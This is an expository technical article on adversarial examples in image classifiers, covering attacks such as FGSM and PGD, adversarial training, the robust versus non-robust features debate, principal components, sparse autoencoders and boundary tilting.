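# Non-robust features and adversarial examples: how input patterns too faint to notice can decide a classifier's output

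## Adversarial examples and three ways a direction can be faint

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "panda" or "truck". A classifier can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly, then fail on most of the same photographs after changes that viewers do not notice. Researchers have known this about deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about the cause.

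A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of changes to the values in fixed proportions. Brightening the whole picture is one direction, and adding a fine speckle that raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour is another. From the picture, the network computes further lists of numbers layer by layer, called its activations, which also form a space with directions. In the literature on robustness, a "feature" is any function that turns an input into a number, whereas in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, it is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction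 in its activations.

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the adversary may use under the chosen norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant models at the field's usual budgets. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5, half the scale, stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

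### The discovery and the linear argument

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". The researchers took a picture and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change (in ℓ2 norm) that would make the network give the picture that label. An exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. Their best-known figure shows a row of altered photographs that look the same as the originals, but are all labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

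Random noise is much less effective than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled half of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space that random sampling seldom hits, and other researchers attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

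Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an adversary can raise the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Every change then increases the score, so if the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

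With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are about equal in magnitude, they typically move the score by less than twice that average. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", after the hiding of messages inside innocent pictures, because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

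Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used this near-linearity to devise an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The attack computes the gradient once, then raises or lowers every pixel's value by a small amount ε, choosing the direction that the gradient predicts will increase the loss. In the paper's example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives a photograph of a panda a new label after a change with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

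In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a simpler, linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. A perturbation of that size is visible on MNIST, though people can still read the digits easily. The perturbation is just the sign pattern of the model's weights, and to a human it does not look like anything that separates a 3 from a 7, even though those weights classified 98.4% of ordinary digits correctly.

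### Stronger attacks, transfer and adversarial training

The usual attack today is projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient sign step. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to that limit, which is the "projection", and repeats the process with a new gradient. (Raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative, hence the name.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better, but granted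 that rare, worse perturbations might exist that such attacks would not find.

An attack of this kind needs access to the model, but the adversarial examples it produces often fool other models trained separately, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer from the start, even between networks trained on disjoint halves of a dataset. In one of their MNIST comparisons, examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger Gaussian noise caused none. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier examples made for a deep network, the two models chose the same wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. They proposed that different networks trained on the same task all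 come to resemble the same linear classifier.

The main defence is adversarial training. Standard training adjusts a network to minimise its average loss on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attack can find within the budget, repeating the attack throughout training. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss and training chooses the parameters that minimise that maximum. For CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. With standard training, the same architecture reaches 95.2% on ordinary images.

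Both figures have improved since, but robust models are still less accurate on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ budget in Bunzel's comparison gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks, whereas the best standard model gets 99.5% of ordinary images right. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model for that budget with a standard one of the same or a related design, the robust models' accuracy on ordinary images was still 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

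### Variance, principal components and sparse autoencoders

So far, a perturbation has been faint because people overlook it. A direction can also be faint in a statistical sense, when the data vary little along it, whether or not a person would notice it. Projecting every picture in a dataset onto a direction gives one number per picture. The variance of those numbers, their average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the dataset varies along that direction. The same calculation works for activations.

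Principal component analysis ranks directions by this measure. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component, roughly the overall size of a tooth, accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and the second, an aspect of shape, accounts for 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot keeps over 95% of the variation. Analysts commonly keep enough components to reach a chosen share,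 often 70%, and drop the rest.

A sparse autoencoder is a newer tool for taking activations apart. Researchers use it because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so that the directions of different features overlap and no perpendicular set of axes can separate them all. The autoencoder is itself a small network. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, a, of which nearly all are zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied to a small language model, training minimises

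‖x − x̂‖₂² + α‖a‖₁,

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus α times the sum of the absolute values in a. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few entries, with α setting the exchange rate between them. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest entries. Researchers hope that each learned direction will match one feature that a person can name.

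### Three senses of "faint"

A direction can be faint in three senses. People may not notice the pattern in a picture, the data or the network's activations may vary little along the direction, or an explanation of the model may include little of it. The third can happen because an analyst dropped the components that contain the direction, or because it lies in the part of x that a sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The first sense depends on the viewer, the second on the dataset, and the third on the method of explanation.

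A direction can be faint in one sense but not another, although the senses often coincide and are easy to confuse. If a photograph is brightened by 1/255, nobody will see the difference, yet overall brightness is a direction of high variance because photographs differ greatly in it. Conversely, a white square in the corner of one picture in a thousand is obvious to anyone who looks at that picture, but it adds almost nothing to the variance of the collection.

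The third sense often follows the second because many explanation methods use variance as their measure of success. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, rebuilt 768-number activations of an image model from a dictionary of 8,192 entries and judged the reconstruction mainly by its explained variance, which was 0.9978. That score is very good, but it would be almost the same if the missing 0.2% contained a direction on which the model's output depended. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists a sparse autoencoder variant that instead compares the model's original outputs with its outputs when it runs on the rebuilt activations. By that measure, leaving out a direction with little variance but a large effect on the output counts as a large error.

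None of the three senses measures influence on an output. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) illustrates this for variance with weather records from Cardiff Airport, used to predict the height of the cloud base. Air temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) mostly rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. But cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures. The last principal component, approximately this difference, held only 0.4% of the total variance but was easily the best predictor.

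A feature can also be faint inside a network and still decide its output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits to report two independent facts. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each fact decided one of its two outputs. In a figure from their follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature accounts for about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one.

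In the airport example and in Lampinen's network, the faint direction matters because it carries information. The cloud base depends on humidity, and one of the network's outputs has to report the hard feature. With adversarial perturbations, it is harder to tell whether a faint direction decides the output because it carries information about the label or because the trained model happens to be sensitive to it. The linear argument doesn't settle this, because it explains only how tiny changes to many pixels add up once the weights have their values. A weight may have its value because its pixel helps to predict the label, or because nothing in training pushed it towards zero.

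The transfer of adversarial examples between models and the accuracy lost in adversarial training also don't settle whether perturbations exploit predictive patterns in the data or quirks of the model. If they exploit predictive patterns, separately trained models should share the weakness, and a model that stops using those patterns should lose accuracy. Both happen. But models built and trained in similar ways could also share quirks, and Mądry and colleagues traced some of the lost accuracy to limited capacity, since resisting an adversary requires a more complicated boundary between classes than sorting ordinary pictures does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that the patterns are informative in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but they allowed that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Both explanations can be true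 of one network, for different directions.

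## Theory: when a low-variance direction carries the label

If adversarial perturbations exploit informative patterns, some patterns must predict the label well even though a change too small to notice can reverse them. A made-up task with two numbers per input shows that such a pattern can exist and that the most accurate classifier will rely on it.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number, x₁, is y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the two classes centre on +1 and −1 and overlap substantially. The second number, x₂, is 0.02y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its classes centre on +0.02 and −0.02, but they overlap less because the noise is small relative to the gap between them. Guessing y from the sign of x₁ is right 84.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for x₂. Yet x₂ holds only about 0.025% of the total variance. On a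 scatter plot with the same scale on both axes, the points would seem to lie on a line.

The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its noise variance, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0.02/0.01² = 200 for x₂. It predicts the sign of x₁ + 200x₂. This score averages 5y with a standard deviation of √5, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. If an adversary moves x₂ by 0.04 against the label, the mean of x₂ changes from 0.02y to −0.02y, and its contribution to the score changes from 4y to −4y. The average score then changes from 5y to −3y, and accuracy falls to about 9%. Moving x₁ by 0.04 as well makes almost no difference.

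| Numbers used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when each number moves 0.04 against the label |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 84.1% | 83% |
| x₂ only | 97.7% | 2% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 98.7% | 9% |

This classifier has the best weights that unlimited data could give. It fails under attack because it uses x₂, which is the better evidence.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" in the robustness sense, for any function f of the input, and scale it to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

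E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. With balanced classes, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where "inf" is the lowest value over all perturbations δ that the adversary may apply to x. It stands inside the average, so the adversary can choose a different perturbation for every input, knowing its label. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. In other words, its average correlation with the label under attack is negative.

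In the example, x₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with the label and x₂ has a correlation of 0.89. With a budget of 0.04, these correlations fall to 0.68 and −0.89, so x₁ is robust and x₂ is useful but non-robust. With a budget of 0.01, x₂'s correlation would fall only to 0.45, so it would count as robust. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the budget as well as the data.

In the same framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and takes the sign, C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f f(x)). The simplest loss for training it is

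−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ].

Each feature lowers this loss in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness, so standard training does not favor x₁ over x₂. Under adversarial training, a feature that the adversary can reverse raises the loss.

Later papers adjust these definitions, sometimes changing which features count as non-robust. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, measure a feature by its accuracy as a classifier instead of its correlation, and call it non-robust only if an attack drives that accuracy to about zero. Under an attack with a budget of 0.025, x₂ has a correlation of −0.22 but still classifies 31% of inputs correctly, so it is non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition but robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the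 definition to several classes: a feature for class c is non-robust if the attack leaves it correlated with another class. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) measures usefulness and robustness separately on different distributions, since a feature that helps with one task may be useless for another.

### Goh's formula

The infimum is usually hard to compute, but for linear features Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived an exact expression. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be their covariance matrix. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the inputs divided by its own standard deviation:

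f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖Σ, where ‖a‖Σ = √(aᵀΣa).

Because f is linear, a perturbation δ adds the same amount, aᵀδ/‖a‖Σ, wherever x lies. The adversary wants y · aᵀδ as low as possible. Whenever the budget permits δ it also permits −δ, so the label makes no difference to how low this can go. The lowest value is −ε‖a‖∗, where the dual norm ‖a‖∗ is the largest value of aᵀδ over perturbations of size at most 1. Averaging over the data gives

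E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] = E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖Σ.

Robust usefulness is therefore ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. Under an ℓ2 budget the dual norm is ordinary length, so for a direction of length 1 the penalty is ε divided by the standard deviation of the data along that direction. Principal components are directions of this kind. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, its penalty is ten times as large. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.41 for x₁ and 0.022 for x₂, and a budget of 0.04 gives penalties of 0.03 and 1.79. (The two axes are not exactly principal components, because x₁ and x₂ both follow the label and so correlate with each other, but the formula holds for any direction.)

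Since usefulness cannot exceed 1, a direction whose standard deviation is below ε is always non-robust, however well it predicts. A high-variance direction can also be non-robust if the gap between the classes is small. For a direction of length 1 with standard deviation s and each class mean at distance m from zero, the formula becomes (m − ε)/s, which is negative whenever m is less than ε. A high-variance direction with m below ε is only weakly useful under an ℓ2 budget, but this is not true for every norm.

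Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A pattern spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image then has about 55 times the penalty of a pattern confined to one value, if the data vary equally along both. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same summing of many tiny changes in their linear argument.

### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of the two-number task. Inputs with label y come from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance S. S describes the spread within one class, whereas Goh's Σ also includes the gap between the classes. A learner estimates μ and S by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It then classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀS⁻¹μ. With μ = (1, 0.02) and noise variances of 1 and 0.0001, the weights are again 1 and 200.

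The matrix S⁻¹ also defines the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), which measures a change δ in units of the noise. A step of 0.04 along x₁ has a Mahalanobis length of 0.04, and the same step along x₂ has a length of 4. Both steps have an ℓ2 length of 0.04, so they use the same amount of an ℓ2 budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability in this model to the mismatch between ℓ2 and Mahalanobis distance, and they prove three theorems about it.

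Theorem 1 gives the extra loss that an adversary can cause. Instead of obeying a hard limit, the adversary here pays a cost for the size of the perturbation, at a rate C that has to be at least 1 divided by the smallest variance. With d inputs, the extra loss is

tr[ (I + (C·S − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the inputs have independent noise, one with noise variance v contributes (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1, which grows without limit as v falls towards 1/C. In the example with C = 20,000, x₂ contributes 3 and x₁ contributes 0.0001. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when every direction has an equal share. Dividing the noise equally between x₁ and x₂ would reduce the total from 3 to 0.0004.

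Theorem 2 concerns training against an adversary with an ℓ2 budget. The learner still finds the true mean, but replaces the covariance with

Sᵣ = ½S + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)S + ¼S² ),

where λ falls as the budget rises. The formula holds for budgets below some threshold, and the proof limits the average squared size of the perturbation, which comes to the same thing as a strict limit when there are many dimensions. The added multiple of the identity matrix makes every direction look noisier, and this matters most where there was little noise to begin with. With a budget of about 0.01, the learned noise variance of x₂ is four times its true value, while that of x₁ rises by 0.04%. The weight on x₂ therefore drops from 200 to 50. Ordinary accuracy slips from 98.7% to 96.3%, and accuracy when x₂ moves by 0.04 against the label rises from 9% to 50%.

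Theorem 3 compares the gradient of the classifier, the direction in which its score rises fastest, with the line joining the two class means. For the least favourable choice of μ, the gradient of the robustly trained classifier f_r lies closer to that line than the gradient of the standard classifier f does:

min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f_r) > min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f).

In the example, the angle is 88.6° for the standard classifier and 87.7° after the robust training just described. The standard classifier is therefore most sensitive in a direction almost perpendicular to the difference between the two class averages. This may help explain why perturbations for ordinary networks look like noise, while those for robust networks often resemble the target class.

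These theorems, however, are about likelihood, not accuracy. Their adversary makes each input as improbable as possible for its own class by pushing it further from the class mean, on whichever side it already lies. Half the time, this moves the input away from the boundary between the classes. The fall in accuracy from 98.7% to 9% comes from the direct calculation, in which the adversary always pushes the input toward the other class.

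### Many weak features

The Gaussian model extends an earlier one in which any single weak feature barely predicts the label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives each input one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₁ equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, for some small η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any weak feature alone gives the right label 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise by a factor of 100, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

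An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then gives the wrong label as often as it gave the correct one before the attack. The same budget hardly changes x₁, which takes only the values +1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ here being an error rate), its accuracy against an adversary with a budget of at least 2η is at most

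(p / (1 − p)) · δ.

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. To see why, suppose the adversary reverses the weak features of a typical input from class +1, which has x₁ = +1. The input now looks exactly like an unusual input from class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to get those unusual inputs right, so it must follow the weak features when they conflict with x₁, and it will misclassify the attacked input. The bound still allows 95% accuracy both with and without an attack, which a classifier can achieve by using x₁ alone. In a second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues showed that standard training gives a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained to separate classes by a wide margin) above 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives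 it accuracy p on both.

Adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers in this model. Classifiers trained on separate samples from the distribution all learn to rely on the weak features, so shifting every weak feature against the label fools all of them.

The non-robust direction in this model has high variance. Each weak feature has about the same variance as x₁, and the variance along the direction that sums them is about ten times as large. This direction is non-robust because an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary change 10,000 numbers at once. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 6, nearly twice the standard deviation along that direction. Goh's formula also applies here, giving a usefulness of 0.95 and a penalty of 1.90. A direction can therefore be non-robust either because the data vary little along it or because its pattern is spread thinly over many inputs.

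To check the model on real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels improved accuracy but reduced robustness. They noted that with limited training data, noise alone can produce brittle weights like these, so the result fits the model but doesn't rule out other causes.

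In both models, robustness reduces accuracy, but this is not true of every distribution. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though standard training still produces a fragile one. For two equally common Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ adversary, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives an exact condition for the most robust classifier to be also the most accurate. The inputs that the most accurate classifier uses must all have class means of the same size, at least ε, and no unused input may have a larger one. The two-number example, with means of 1 and 0.02, is far from meeting this condition. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, also derived conditions on the data under which the best possible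 classifier is robust or vulnerable. In the simple models of *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features, and the open problem is to identify the useful ones and find robust replacements for them.

Linear models are of little help in predicting what a neural network will learn when several solutions are available. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) point to a Gaussian model with ℓ2 perturbations in which standard and adversarial training converge to the same solution. In that model, standard training should already give robust classifiers. They therefore studied a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the class, like a cat's ear, and many contain a weak non-robust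 feature, about as strong as the noise. They proved that the network mainly learns the non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones.

Their proof requires a very large number of weak, non-robust patches. The strengths of these patches, each raised to at least the third power, must add up to far more than the same sum for the robust patches. If each robust patch is ten times as strong as a non-robust one, an image needs well over a thousand non-robust patches for every robust one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) borrows the idea of a few strong features and many weak ones to build synthetic data, and calls it an approximation. The original definitions do not mention strength, although a weak enough feature is always non-robust under an ℓ2 budget.

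### Trucks and frogs

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in real images by taking the principal components of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs and plotting the usefulness of each against its robustness. If real images resembled the two-number example, some components would have low variance and correlate strongly with the label, but none stood out. The low-variance components, which are fine-grained patterns, were less robust, as the formula requires, but also less useful.

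Goh then built such features by combining components. In one construction, which follows Tsipras and colleagues, he discarded every component above a certain level of robustness, gave each remaining one the sign of its correlation with the label, and added them up. The sum was useful and non-robust, even though its parts were nearly useless on their own. For this pair of classes, then, the label information in low-variance directions is real but spread across many of them, more like the 10,000 weak features than like x₂.

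That finding covers only linear functions of the pixels, and a network can compute many others. Tsilivis and Kempe extended the search with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that determines what an extremely wide network learns when trained in very small steps. The kernel's eigenvectors split the network's prediction into a sum of separate features, and the eigenvalues play the role that variance plays for principal components. They measured each feature's accuracy on held-out pictures, with and without an attack. For CIFAR-10 cars and planes, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and fairly easy to interpret (one seemed to follow the dominant colour, another horizontal edges). Many of the first 100 features were individually useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people.

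So single features of the kind missing from Goh's plot do exist once the features are nonlinear, at least in these idealised networks. But when Tsilivis and Kempe filtered them out of a standard model, keeping only the robust features, they could not get a classifier that was both robust and reasonably accurate.

### Is the definition too loose?

Goh's other construction, which he called contamination, exposed a weakness in the definition. He mixed a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one, and the result qualified as useful and non-robust. Suppose the two-number task had a third input x₃, pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature x₁ + 100x₃ predicts the label correctly 76% of the time, and only x₁ contributes to that accuracy. Its correlation with the label is 0.58, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.04 gives a penalty of 2.31, entirely because of x₃. It therefore meets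 the same definition as x₂, although the part the adversary moves contains no information about the label.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, arguing that under it every distribution has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. Such twins are easy to construct because a feature can be any function. For example, ordinary image files store only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. A robust feature such as an animal's furriness therefore has a twin that equals furriness on images with whole-number values and minus furriness on all others. The two are identical on real images, so they are equally useful, but changing one pixel by 0.001 flips the twin's sign. If such functions count as features, we learn nothing about a dataset by finding useful, non-robust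 features in it.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that their framework permits contaminated features but argued that their experiments do not. They had trained networks on perturbed pictures, each relabelled with the class its perturbation targeted. If the perturbations had moved only the useless part of a contaminated feature, the robust part would still have indicated the original class. A network trained on the new labels would then have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong class and failed on ordinary pictures, but the networks did much better than chance. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a more precise definition was still needed. Their reply to Nakkiran addressed his experiments but not the charge of vacuity.

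This defence of the experimental claim is fair, but it leaves the definition as loose as before. Researchers avoid the twins by restricting which functions count as features. Goh uses linear functions, Tsilivis and Kempe use kernel eigenvectors, and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* uses the outputs of a trained network's last layer before the classifier. These restrictions give the definition content, but whether a dataset "has" non-robust features then depends on the chosen family of functions, and often on a particular trained model. A better definition would still not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the theory does not address adversarial examples that make no direct use of such features.

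A version of Nakkiran's twins exists even when features are restricted to linear functions. If the data do not vary along some direction, adding a large multiple of that direction to a robust feature changes nothing on real inputs, but an adversary can then reverse the feature by moving an input along that direction.

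## Theory: when the direction carries no information

A model can also depend heavily on a faint direction that has nothing to do with the label, because training data barely constrain the weight along a direction in which they barely vary. Suppose a linear model scores inputs by w·x, and the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.001 along a unit vector z. Adding 10z to w changes a typical score by 0.01, so the old and new models fit the data almost equally well. But if an adversary moves an input by 0.1 along z, the new model's score shifts by 1 more than the old model's.

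Training does little to correct such a weight. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weight along z changes only in proportion to the inputs' components along z. If those components are all zero, these steps never change it. The weight's final value depends on its starting value, any penalty for large weights, and chance patterns in the training sample that the model can use to reduce its loss.

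### Tilted boundaries

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) worked out the consequences for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin argued that high dimension alone does not explain adversarial examples, because enlarging an image raises the ordinary score and the adversary's contribution in the same proportion. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbations that fooled a support vector machine (SVM) stayed just as visible.

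Their own account compares a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose mean is closer to the input. The wider the angle between the two weight vectors, the closer the boundary lies to the data and the stronger the adversarial examples. Tilting the boundary means leaning the weight vector towards a low-variance direction z. For Gaussian data with variance v_z along z and v along the direction it leans away from, increasing the lean from θ₁ to θ₂ reclassifies a proportion

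(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

of the data. With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, going from 9° to 81° changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs. Going on to 89° brings the total to 1.8%, and the boundary is then about 57 times closer to a typical input than it was at 9°. If v_z is zero, no tilt short of 90° reclassifies anything.

A steep tilt can also lower the error rate, as in the two-number example, where the low-variance number predicts the label. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguished tilting that lowers the error rate from tilting that does not, and suspected that deep networks have the second kind.

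To find out when a standard method would tilt its boundary without classifying new images any better, they made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half, and moving an image to its boundary turned the right half visibly grey. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify better than chance. A regularised SVM, which tolerates some training errors to keep its weights small, stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid classifier. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image by tilting its boundary 87° away from that classifier, along a direction that happened to separate the noise images in training but was useless on new ones. Its adversarial perturbations were a barely visible speckle, much like those that fool deep networks.

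An SVM trained on handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result with no noise images added. The angle grew from 4° to 83° over seven settings, from strong regularisation to weak. Test error was lowest in the middle of this range. As regularisation weakened further, training error approached zero, test error rose, and more of the weight vector lay along low-variance components. None of it lay along components with zero variance, because an SVM can overfit only in directions in which the data vary.

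Regularisation helped only when the SVM worked on raw pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled every principal component to equal variance, a common step called whitening, the regularised SVM misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but changes with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answers. Whitening gives a direction in which the data barely vary the same variance as any other, so a penalty on weights no longer discourages the SVM from using it. Some of the components that dominated this SVM had variance only because of rounding errors.

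*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. That would not identify the cause, because in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training also reduces the weight on low-variance directions that do predict the label.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran produced the same kind of failure in a deep network. Each picture in his dataset is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every pixel +1) or all black (every pixel −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. Every pixel starts at least 0.9 from zero, so a linear classifier that checks whether the average pixel is positive identifies the colour correctly under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9.

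Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation with ε = 0.01 then changed the network's prediction on almost every test picture. Yet the pixel noise is independent of the label, so only brightness predicts it. The variance in every direction perpendicular to overall brightness is about a millionth of the variance in brightness.

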